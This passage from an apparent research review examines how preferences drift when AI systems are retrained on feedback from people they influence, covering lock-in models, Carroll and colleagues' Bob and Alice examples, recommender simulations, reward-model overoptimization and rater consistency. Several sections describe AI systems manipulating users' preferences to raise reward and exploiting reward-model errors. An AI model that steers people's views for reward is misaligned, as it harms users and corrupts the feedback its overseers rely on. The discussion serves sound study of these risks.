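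In some models, the speed of updating can also change what retraining converges to. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study people who each receive one private clue about an unknown quantity and then learn only from their contacts and an AI system. The system trains on a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result. Beliefs always converge to a consensus, and the study examines how far that consensus lies from the average of the original clues.

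They find a threshold for how quickly the system can replace its old output with current beliefs. If it updates slowly enough, a single range of training weights brings the consensus closer to that average across all the social networks and patterns of AI use considered. If it updates too quickly, no such range exists. People in a majority group mostly listen to one another, so their beliefs soon carry too much weight. A fast system learns this distortion and feeds it back to everyone.

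The results differ because outside information arrives at different times. In Hardt's rule, s enters again in every round, so the models reach the same limit at any speed. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the private clues arrive only at the start, and the speed of updating helps determine whose clues survive. Shorter cycles are therefore riskier for preferences that people form once and then mostly discuss with others and with the assistant. They are less risky for preferences that people keep updating from experience, such as whether a recipe turned out well.

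### The lock-in model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a bleaker result. "Lock-in" here means that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays that way. In the paper's formal model, one AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number, and all keep receiving new measurements with random errors. The AI system learns the users' current beliefs and combines them, and the users then combine its answer with their own measurements.

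Each participant gives more weight to beliefs with higher stated precision, after multiplying that precision by a level of trust. The AI system's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the AI system is λ₂. A value of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own, and 0.1 means dividing its precision by ten.

The user and the AI system both double count evidence. A user treats the AI system's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes the user's own earlier belief. The AI system then treats the user's strengthened belief as new evidence, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle multiplies the recirculated confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, because the AI system gathers beliefs from N − 1 users.

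Qiu and colleagues prove that, with N participants and trust levels λ₁ and λ₂, everybody eventually finds the true value if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and lock-in to a false value is certain if it is greater than 1. With 101 participants, lock-in is therefore certain if both trust levels exceed 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. At trust levels of 0.12, recirculated confidence grows by 44% per trip and is 38 times as large after ten trips. The confidence that new measurements can justify grows only in proportion to time, so new measurements soon have almost no influence and the early errors remain. At trust levels of 0.09, the group counts its evidence about five times over, which makes it far too confident, but its estimate still improves.

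The threshold for lock-in looks very low for a system with millions of users because it assumes that trust stays fixed as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. In their example, a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI system's trust in each user is 1/(N − 1), so that all the users together count as one source, the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI system more than themselves, regardless of how many users there were. Qiu and colleagues also list factors that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data. They supplement the proof with simulations and an analysis of chat logs.

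The model also concerns beliefs about a fact, and the group can be wrong in it only because that fact has a true value. Preferences about the style or tone of an answer may have no such value. The nearest equivalent is the stable signal, the preference people would have had without the retrained model's influence. Fresh experience may or may not keep supplying that signal.

### Why the two models reach different verdicts

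Both models have a threshold at 1, above which the feedback loop returns more than it receives. Below the threshold, the scores in Hardt's model settle without a penalty, and the participants in Qiu and colleagues' model find the truth. Above it, Hardt's penalty restores convergence by weakening the feedback. A developer could do something similar in the lock-in model by lowering λ₁. For example, if 100 users each trust the AI system at 0.2, keeping λ₁ at or below 0.05 prevents lock-in, but the system then learns less from each user.

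The models differ most in how they weight new evidence. Under Hardt's rule, the stable signal has the same weight in round 100 as in round 1. In the lock-in model above its threshold, old evidence keeps gaining weight because it is double counted, and the share of new evidence falls towards zero.

Another of Hardt's results concerns language models trained on a mixture of new human text and text from the previous model, but the arithmetic applies to any average. The starting error disappears if the shares of fresh data in successive rounds add up to infinity. A constant share of 1% is enough, although halving the error takes 69 rounds. If the fresh share starts at one half and then halves each round, the shares add up to only 1, and 29% of the starting error remains forever. Lock-in follows the second pattern because the share of new evidence shrinks roughly geometrically.

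Reward model training is closer to Hardt's rule. A Bradley-Terry model counts each comparison once and doesn't give a rater more weight for being more certain. A company that trains only on its newest batch also starts each round without accumulated confidence. The lock-in model describes users better if they treat the assistant's agreement as independent support and become harder to persuade. In Hardt's terms, s would then lose influence over time while b rose, and a guarantee that assumes constant values would no longer apply.

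Keeping old data moves reward model training part of the way towards lock-in. Suppose 10% of each new batch is free of the model's influence and the rest matches the current model. If the company trains only on the newest batch, the starting error halves in about seven rounds. If it trains on every batch collected so far, Hardt's formula implies that halving the remaining error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the company has already run. Keeping data for longer helps when preferences drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the model, but here it preserves the influence of the earliest models.

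## Whether preferences changed by AI should be followed

Recollecting preference data can give a developer an accurate picture of what people want now, even when earlier models helped to produce those wants, as in the flattery example. Anyone who calls this a failure is assuming that some other preferences have more authority than the users' present ones. That assumption needs an argument, because no amount of data can justify it.

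### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a formal structure. Reinforcement learning normally uses one reward function to score every action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state: the preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. An action can change the person as well as the situation, so the model needs the probability

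T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that action a, in situation s and with a person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′. They call this a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. If one way of behaving is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI should behave that way. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide whose scores count.

In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it doesn't, he has his original views. His two reward functions are:

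| | AI doesn't show the content | AI shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Over H steps, never showing the content gives a total of 10H. Always showing it gives −100 once and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100(H − 2). Leaving Bob alone therefore gives the higher total over two steps (20 against 0), but converting him does over three (100 against 30). A system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him, although he objects at the start.

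A developer could instead learn Bob's reward function once and use it to score everything afterwards. This protects Bob if he still holds his original views when it is learned. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and add that "even periodically retraining the reward model wouldn't necessarily be sufficient", because the converted Bob may ask for what he is already getting.

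That claim rests on a toy case with two mental states and invented rewards. Its footnote points to an appendix about planning depth (how many steps ahead a system looks before acting), not data collection. The appendix does include something close to retraining, in which the AI re-plans at every step using the person's current reward function, as if the developer could renew the data instantly and for free. This system leaves the original Bob alone and keeps showing conspiracy content to the converted one, so both outcomes are stable.

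Updating the preferences does help in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that keeps using his first reward function encourages him forever, although he scores the result at −10 per step. The re-planning version stops encouraging him once he is unhappy. In these examples, using up-to-date preferences corrects a change the person comes to regret, but not one he comes to endorse.

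A single Bob might also regain his original views permanently by chance. Suppose he returns to them in one step out of twenty. If the developer happens to retrain on his ratings during one of those steps, the new model stops showing him the content and he keeps his original views. But developers usually pool data from many people. If 95% of a large group of Bobs are conspiracy theorists at any given time, the average score is 90 for showing the content and −94.5 for not showing it, and every new batch of ratings gives the same result.

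### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give an AI system. The table shows what the system should do under each objective in Bob's case and in Derek's.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
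| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | Keep him as he started | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
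| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Keep him as he is | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, picked by the developer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of whom may end up worse off than if the AI did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, and both do so by having the AI do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either permits influence that people could reasonably object to or is too cautious to be practical. If each fragment of text counts as a step, ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it and being affected by it. If a whole answer counts as one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward.

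### The case for current preferences

People don't normally have to justify where their preferences came from. Friends, teachers, books and employers shape nearly everything people want, so a rule against preferences with outside causes would exclude most preferences. The assistant's answers also affect the user as they are now, rather than as they were before AI changed their preferences.

Some of the change may also be learning. Suppose a user likes confident answers in January, spends six months with an assistant that admits when it is unsure, finds that this saves her from mistakes, and comes to prefer cautious answers. If the developer kept using her January ratings, it would ignore what she had learned and give her a worse assistant. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately, but should not prevent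 legitimate changes either.

The main objection to following preferences changed by AI comes from work on adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have adjusted to what a person can get. In the standard example, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Jon Elster discusses such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and Carroll and colleagues describe them as changes that people don't intend. If every popular assistant flatters its users, the users' taste for flattery may be an adaptive preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a related warning from feminist and critical race scholarship that preferences about work, care, risk and obedience formed under unequal power are not simply free choices.

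Philosophers disagree about how much this discredits a preference. Carroll and colleagues cite Elster for the view that changing preferences may themselves be a form of irrationality, and Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) for the opposing view. Learning to like what is available can be sensible when people can't get the alternatives, but a developer can't easily use this defense because it decides which answers are available.

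Another limit of the argument from autonomy is that it only supports giving Bob what he now wants. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons also applies the tastes of people who have changed to people who haven't, and Bob's right to his own opinions doesn't justify showing his neighbor the videos Bob prefers.

### The case for earlier preferences

There is a good case for following an earlier preference when the person meant it to guide later choices. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Psychologists have found this pattern in many settings. Kanwal and Tran write that people often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. They also describe preferences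 as layered, with short-term wants at one level and practical goals, identity and values at others. Alice may therefore still care about her health when she asks for fast food.

Following a person's earlier preferences also removes one motive for manipulation. If the assistant is rewarded for Alice's future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than helping her eat well. Alice would be truly satisfied, but her earlier self, who made the first request, might be horrified. An assistant that follows only her earlier preferences gains nothing directly from changing her mind, although Derek's case shows it may still change a person as a side effect.

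If a model follows only the preferences people had before AI influenced them, it can't adjust when they outgrow their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them by himself. It is also unclear how far back to go for preferences that AI hasn't influenced. By the time a company collects its January data, people may have spent years using its earlier models or a competitor's.

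### The case for preferences people would have had without the AI

A third answer is to follow the preferences that people would have today if the AI had never influenced them. Charlie could then outgrow his old habits of thought, while Bob's conversion wouldn't count. This standard accepts outside drift and removes AI-induced drift.

Judging whether AI changed a preference requires a definition of "without the AI". Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a system that does nothing, and acknowledge that this is hard to define in practice. Studies of social media have compared recommendation algorithms with a feed in date order, other algorithms, random recommendations and no platform at all. For a chat assistant, the alternative could be a rival assistant, a search engine or a world without chatbots. A user's taste for short answers might be due to AI if the comparison is with a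 world without chatbots, but not if it is with a rival assistant.

Nobody can observe these preferences in people who have used the system, so a developer has to estimate them, either from comparison groups or from a model of how the system changes its users. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong et al., 2024) calls for more models of the second kind. Its review of work on recommender systems found that researchers had mostly used such models to anticipate or control effects on society, and less often to monitor real interactions.

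Even a perfect estimate of what people would prefer without AI's influence may not be worth following. A user who had learned from AI to value cautious answers would go back to getting confident ones. AI tutors and therapy chatbots would lose much of their purpose, because people use them to change. Preferences can also get worse without AI. For example, someone might meet a persuasive conspiracy theorist at work. Kanwal and Tran argue that no starting point is neutral, because anything that structures how people interact makes some choices easier and others harder.

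### Why the data cannot decide

Carroll and colleagues' personal trainer example is mathematically the same as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she'll be too tired to welcome it.

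Diana's case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, but many people who object to converting Bob would be glad to see Diana exercise. No general rule that uses only the rewards and transitions can satisfy them, because it would change both people or neither. Carroll and colleagues label nudging Diana as hard to assess, since she may have a right to be left alone.

Recollected preference data would match in the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of people in Bob's or Diana's position who choose the AI's intervention would rise from almost none in the first batch to almost all in the second. Larger samples, shorter cycles and exact dates would only make the measurement of this change more precise.

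One reply is that the example leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that developers could ever collect everything relevant. More information would separate the two cases, but that information is about how and why a person changed, which a record of their preferred answers doesn't include. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar view from their kidney study, where no AI had influenced anyone. They say that whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither depends on whether the person has adopted new values or the change is arbitrary, which is hard to tell from choices alone.

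Another reply is that converting Bob is better if the converted Bob gains more than the original Bob loses. This assumes that scores from different times are on one scale and can be added. Carroll and colleagues point out that the original Bob could block his conversion by reporting a larger loss, that the converted Bob could respond by reporting a larger gain, and that this escalation would never end.

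Preference data make this problem worse because they show only differences in reward. Subtracting 150 from both of the converted Bob's scores would give −250 and −50 without changing his choices. But always showing the content would then give a reward of −100 at the first step and −50 at every later step, and converting him would never be worthwhile. A developer can't determine from comparisons which pair of scores is right.

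### Agreement before and after

Philosophers have faced the same problem with nudges, the small changes that governments and companies make to steer people's decisions. Carroll and colleagues report a test from Paul and Sunstein (2019), under which a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Pettigrew (2022) objects that a manipulative nudge can cause people to approve of it afterwards, and suggests that they should agree both before and after. ParetoUD extends this idea to a long series of actions. It is the safest of these tests against manipulation, but it stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

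The standard may be less strict if the developer asks people about the change itself. Diana might dislike each nudge on the couch but still have installed the trainer to get them, knowing she could switch it off. Bob, by contrast, never asked anyone to change his views. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework can't directly express preferences about how one's own preferences should change, and suggest adding them.

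A company could collect such judgments alongside its ordinary comparisons. In January it might ask users whether they would want an assistant that led them to care more about praise and less about accuracy, and in July it could ask again. A company that keeps only its newest batch would lose the January answers. The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that what people want changes more often than what they want to want, and that what they want to want can serve as a standard for judging what they want, as long as the two don't change together. If six months of flattery had changed both, the July answers would no longer help the company judge the change.

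## Simulations of drift and of feedback

Researchers who simulate users decide how the users' preferences change, so they know what those users would prefer today if they had never used the assistant, which a company rarely knows about its real users. They can measure exactly how far a trained model misses the users' preferences and compare remedies under identical conditions, but their results depend on the kind of change they built in.

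### Preferences that change on a schedule

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO, their method of giving old comparisons less weight, on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter assistant that Meta released in 2023. They spread the training comparisons over 100 time steps, changed the preferences during those steps, and tested the trained model on the preferences of step 101. They measured the share of new answer pairs in which the model ranked the preferred answer higher.

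One dataset came from international surveys about global issues. The labels followed the answers of Americans in the first third of the steps and those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil in the last third, shifting gradually in between. Son and colleagues kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. NS-DPO reached an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that weight all comparisons equally. The labels were random draws from the survey shares, which limited the accuracy any method could reach. If 65% of a country prefers an answer, even a perfect forecast matches such a draw only 65% of the time.

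In a second dataset, preferences changed suddenly. Son and colleagues used one existing reward model to simulate the old raters and another to simulate the new ones, and switched between them at step 51, 66 or 81. They also varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. Up to 70%, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO did about equally well. With more disagreement and a late switch, NS-DPO's accuracy was as much as 20 points higher. With 500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance cannot explain a 20-point gap.

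The gap comes from how much weight each method gives the new preferences. When preferences switch at step 81, only 20 of the 100 steps contain the new ones, so ordinary DPO gives them 20% of the weight and mostly learns the old preferences. Son and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95 per step raises the new preferences' share to about 65%. When the switch comes at step 51, the new preferences have half the weight without discounting and 93% with it.

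In a third experiment, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, on prompts where the two often conflict. Son and colleagues calculated the discount factor from the time of the switch. For a switch at step 81, their formula gives 0.76, which leaves almost no weight on labels from before the switch. A developer would not know in advance when the switch would happen, so this result is closer to a best case. When the same change happened gradually, NS-DPO still beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points, though its accuracy depended on the discount factor.

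The choice mattered less in their small synthetic simulation, where accuracy stayed above 80% for every discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97, including the roughly 0.94 that their theory recommends for this case. Results were more sensitive to the length of a sliding window. Long windows included older, conflicting labels, while a 10-step window gave similar final accuracy but slower training.

Son and colleagues also tested NS-DPO without any drift, and it matched ordinary DPO. With a discount factor of 0.95, the 10,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted ones, so the result suggests that 3,900 were enough to train the model. A company with only a few hundred comparisons could still lose accuracy by discounting them.

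Another variant added the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend, and left the training otherwise unchanged. It did little better than ordinary DPO, possibly because step 101 never appeared in the training data and the model had to extrapolate. In this experiment, dates helped only when the developer used them to set the weights.

These results do not show how fast real preferences change. A time step has no length in days, and the experimenters chose to have American opinion turn into Japanese opinion within 100 steps. A company could use the experiments to rank training methods for a given drift, but not to decide whether to retrain every week or every year.

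### Drift that affects only some users

Only some people change their minds. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated this with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The language models stay fixed while a small reward model learns each user's preferences, picks one of four recorded answers, and then receives the user's rating of that answer only.

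After the initial training, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy inverted some users' ratings, so that each of these users' favorite answer became their least favorite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen answers, rescaled from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

| Users with inverted ratings | Random choice | Frozen model | Simple updating | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
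| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

The frozen model never learns from the new ratings. When half the users changed, it did no better than choosing at random, and when three quarters changed, it did worse. Simple updating retrains the reward model on new ratings and always picks the answer with the highest prediction. In the last row, it gained 14 points over the frozen model, three times the further gain from PEARL. Most of the benefit therefore came simply from collecting new ratings.

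Simple updating has a weakness, which is that it rarely tries answers it has written off and so learns slowly that a user has come to like them. PEARL picks the answer with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × ε × σ,

where ε is a running average of the recent prediction errors for that user, and σ is the model's uncertainty about the answer. The system experiments more with users it has been getting wrong. Standard methods of this kind reduce σ with every observation and never raise it again. When an error is larger than usual for a user, PEARL raises σ for answers with similar features, by an amount that grows with the square of the error. It keeps its confidence about everything else.

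With half the users inverted, this selective forgetting raised the score by 2.5 points. Methods that forget evenly did worse. Discounting scored 0.614 or 0.581, depending on the factor, and the best sliding window scored 0.560, compared with 0.616 for the same system with no forgetting of this kind. Restarting when errors became too large did slightly better, at 0.621.

This experiment tests something different from Son and colleagues', so the results don't necessarily conflict. All the updating methods in PEARL's comparison already refit their predictions on at most the 2,000 most recent ratings, and they differ in how they choose which answers to try, not in how much old data they train on. The sliding windows were also very short for this purpose, since the longest held 1,000 interactions, fewer than one per user.

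PEARL's advantage also depends on replaying the same interactions over ten passes, whereas real users seldom ask the same question ten times. After a single pass, PEARL was 1.3 points behind simple updating when 25% of users had inverted ratings, about level at 50%, and 4.7 points ahead at 75%. In a milder test, three quarters of the users moved to inverted ratings over three passes and then stayed there. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of simple updating, but only 0.2 points of that lead came from selective forgetting, and the rest came from exploring more with users whose ratings were hard to predict.

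Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate their method with people who change in one respect, such as someone who starts to want longer answers but values accuracy as much as before. The inversion is much cruder because it reverses all of the affected users' preferences, including any preference for accuracy, so the drift is partial only in the number of people it affects. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also left out drift that continues indefinitely, because they consider it unrealistic and expect preferences to settle after a transition. That is plausible for a person who moves house or changes jobs, but the simulation cannot test whether it is true of real users.

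### Repeated rounds with a rater who never changes

Both of these simulations used answers from a fixed collection. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the reverse case in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. There, the assistant keeps changing while the preferences stay the same, which isolates policy shift.

The rater was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, called the gold model. In each of four rounds, the latest assistant wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. A second reward model, about a hundredth the size of the gold model, learned from these choices, and the assistant then trained against this smaller model. The assistant had 410 million parameters, far fewer than commercial assistants.

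The small model makes mistakes, and the assistant learns to exploit them during reinforcement learning. Past a certain point, the assistant's score from the small model keeps rising while its score from the gold model falls, which researchers call overoptimization. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero as the assistant moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance when each round began from the original assistant. The small model's scores also moved closer to the gold model's with each round, because its training data now included answers like those it was scoring.

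These gains appeared even when the small model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons, so they did not depend on having more data. They also can't have come from tracking changes in preferences, because the rater never changed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of handling the older comparisons. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training on a smaller sample drawn from every round did worse, though slightly better than training on only the newest batch, which was the same size. By round four, the full collection contained 4,000 comparisons and the other two sets contained 1,000 each. Mixing old and new data at a fixed size helped so little that the full collection's advantage probably came mostly from its size, which is also Wolf and colleagues' explanation.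 Averaging the reward models from successive rounds took less computation but did not match training on the full collection. With a larger reward model, combining the scores of all rounds' models came close.

Old labels never became outdated in this experiment, so there was no reason to discard them. Discounting old data helped in Son and colleagues' experiment because they had set it up so that the old data were wrong. A company therefore needs some idea of why its batches differ before it can use a rule from either experiment.

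Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round from the previous round's assistant instead of the original one. When that assistant had overoptimized, further rounds with new labels usually failed to correct it, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting partway between the original assistant and the previous round's gave steady improvement, but scores stayed below those from starting over. A company that recollects data but continues training its current assistant may therefore keep the faults that the new data reveal.

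Wolf and colleagues connect their experiment to performative prediction, because the reward model shapes the answers it later scores. But reinforcement learning can turn a slight change in reward into a large change in behavior, so the proof that retraining converges does not apply to this feedback loop.

### Recommenders that change their users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) extends the feedback loop to users by simulating how their preferences change in response to what a recommender shows them. It compares an ordinary recommender with one penalized for shifting preferences, and scores both in three ways.

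| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Penalized recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those that users have after its influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those that users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those that users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that collects only current preferences would have only the results in the first row. It would choose the ordinary recommender, which scores 42% higher there, and new ratings from the same users would support the decision. By the other two standards, the ordinary recommender scores below zero and the penalized one is much better. Bob's case showed the same pattern with four invented rewards, but here it arose from ordinary training, without anyone making it the recommender's goal to change users' preferences.

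These figures come from recommenders trained with access to the exact rules by which the simulated users change. No company has such rules for real people, so the researchers also trained recommenders in a simulator that only estimated the rules. They then tested these recommenders on simulated users who followed the exact rules. The ordinary recommender scored 6.40 by the preferences it had induced, but −1.83 by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations. The penalized recommender scored 5.48 and 4.43, respectively. An imperfect model of how users change was therefore good enough to train a recommender that avoided most of the damage.

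The estimated model was less reliable for measuring the damage. By the standard of random recommendations, it gave the ordinary recommender a score of 1.48 when the true score was −1.83. It still ranked the penalized recommender higher, but predicted less than half of its real advantage. A company using such an estimate might conclude that its system was good but not as good as the alternative, when users without its influence would have given it a negative score.

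The simulation assumes that recommendations can change preferences, so it offers no evidence about whether real recommenders do this or how strongly. The harm it measures also depends on the baseline, since a stream of random items influences people too. But it does let researchers compare the same user with and without the recommender.

### One hundred agents and one authority

Qiu and colleagues supplemented their mathematical model of lock-in with a simulation in which language models play both the users and the AI system. Each of the 100 agents runs on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and holds a view on a controversial question. The four questions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether population decline is good for future generations.

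In every round, the agents consult an authority that they believe to be an expert. The authority is another copy of GPT-4.1-Nano, and its only information about the question is the agents' current statements. It summarizes these statements, and the agents revise their views according to a level of trust the researchers assigned, such as "high trust". Another model rates each agent's view on a scale from 0 to 1, where the ends are two opposing positions taken from the Reddit posts.

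The agents' views converged on all four questions, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. The agents began in two opposing camps, with an average near 0.5, on whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that views converged to the extremes across eight runs and with different starting distributions.

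Some convergence is unsurprising when every agent repeatedly hears the same summary, but where the views ended up is harder to explain. If each agent only moved partway towards the group's average, the average would stay at 0.5 and everyone would finish there, so something else must have pushed the group to one side.

One possible cause is the language model's own opinion, since GPT-4.1-Nano wrote both the summaries and the agents' replies. Even a slight leaning can build up, since a push that closed 1% of the remaining distance to that opinion each round would close 87% of the original distance in 200 rounds. Another possible cause is a tendency to favor popular views, which Qiu and colleagues mention as a known feature of language models. This would turn a small majority into a large one. Researchers could separate the two by starting the agents from a mirror image of the original distribution.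 The group should finish on the same side as before if the model's own opinion is responsible, and on the opposite side if the tendency to favor popular views is.

A score near 0.9 also doesn't necessarily mean fanaticism. Some agents went from warning about a shrinking workforce to saying that population decline is beneficial if countries manage it well. On another question, a statement blaming Trump was replaced by one that spread the blame across society, politics and the media. Qiu and colleagues describe the second change as moderation. These results show a loss of variety more clearly than a rise in extremism.

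The simulation resembles recollection under ideal conditions in one respect, because the authority reads every agent's current view in every round, without delay or sampling error. The agents still lost most of their initial disagreement. But the authority only reads these views in its prompt, and no model is retrained on preference data. The agents are also language models instructed to trust the authority, so real users may be more stubborn.

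The agents also have no other source of information about the question. The simulation cannot test the mathematical model's threshold for lock-in because the agents do not make new measurements, as users do in that model. Qiu and colleagues would like future simulations to give the agents new evidence alongside the authority's opinion.

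## Repeated measurement of raters and the effect of replacing them

A simulation can assume any speed of drift, but a company needs to know how fast preferences actually change. It could measure this directly by showing the same people the same pairs of AI answers months or years apart. No published study appears to have done this with enough people to tell a slow change in preferences from ordinary inconsistency. Existing data are little help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same person rarely rates the same answer twice in the most widely used datasets. The nearest evidence comes from short retests, public votes and one two-year follow-up.

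### How often people repeat their own judgments

The closest retest with AI answers covers three days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten paid participants recruited through the website Prolific judged the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference may be due to chance. The researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially, so agreement might be lower for ordinary pairs.

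Random error alone could produce this result. If every rater has a fixed preference but picks the other answer by accident 20% of the time, a rater's two judgments of the same pair agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Errors this frequent would also make any measured shift in preferences 40% smaller than the true shift.

Other labeling tasks give similar figures. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) reports that annotators contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks, such as recognizing offensive text. Sixteen Prolific workers labeled 50 items for each task and repeated the work two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all of these items, so annotators would probably contradict themselves less on easier ones. *Consistency is Key* also searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that measured how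 often annotators agreed with themselves.

In PRISM, the dataset of AI ratings that the PEARL simulation used, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these cases (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which is hard to explain as a change of taste.

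If inconsistency grows with time, a constant error rate cannot fully explain it. *Consistency is Key* cites two studies in which self-agreement fell as the interval grew, one using intervals from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models fitted to a person's choices also became less alike as more time passed between sessions. But people may repeat earlier answers they remember, so self-agreement would decline as memory fades even if no preference had changed.

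Raters can switch often without any drift. If 16% of raters switch from the short answer to the long one and another 16% switch the other way, the average stays the same. Drift shows up as an imbalance between the two directions, which can be checked with McNemar's test. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, applied this test to two annotators who each relabeled 80 items without knowing which were repeats. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The other changed two labels to "annoying" and none back, which is too few to test. Yet the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches of recent papers, so a set of repeats can easily be too small to reveal a shift.

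Measuring slow drift takes many repeated comparisons. With n repeats and a switching rate of 32%, the net change has a standard error of about √(0.32/n), or 6.5 percentage points for the 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. At a drift of 0.1 point a month, preferences would move 1.2 points in a year, and reducing the standard error to half that movement, 0.6 points, would take about 9,000 repeats. Using different raters at each date would take about 14,000 comparisons per date, because the raters' individual differences would no longer cancel out.

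### Public votes and a two-year follow-up

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, provides a longer record with far more judgments. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Any change in the votes on such a pair must come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

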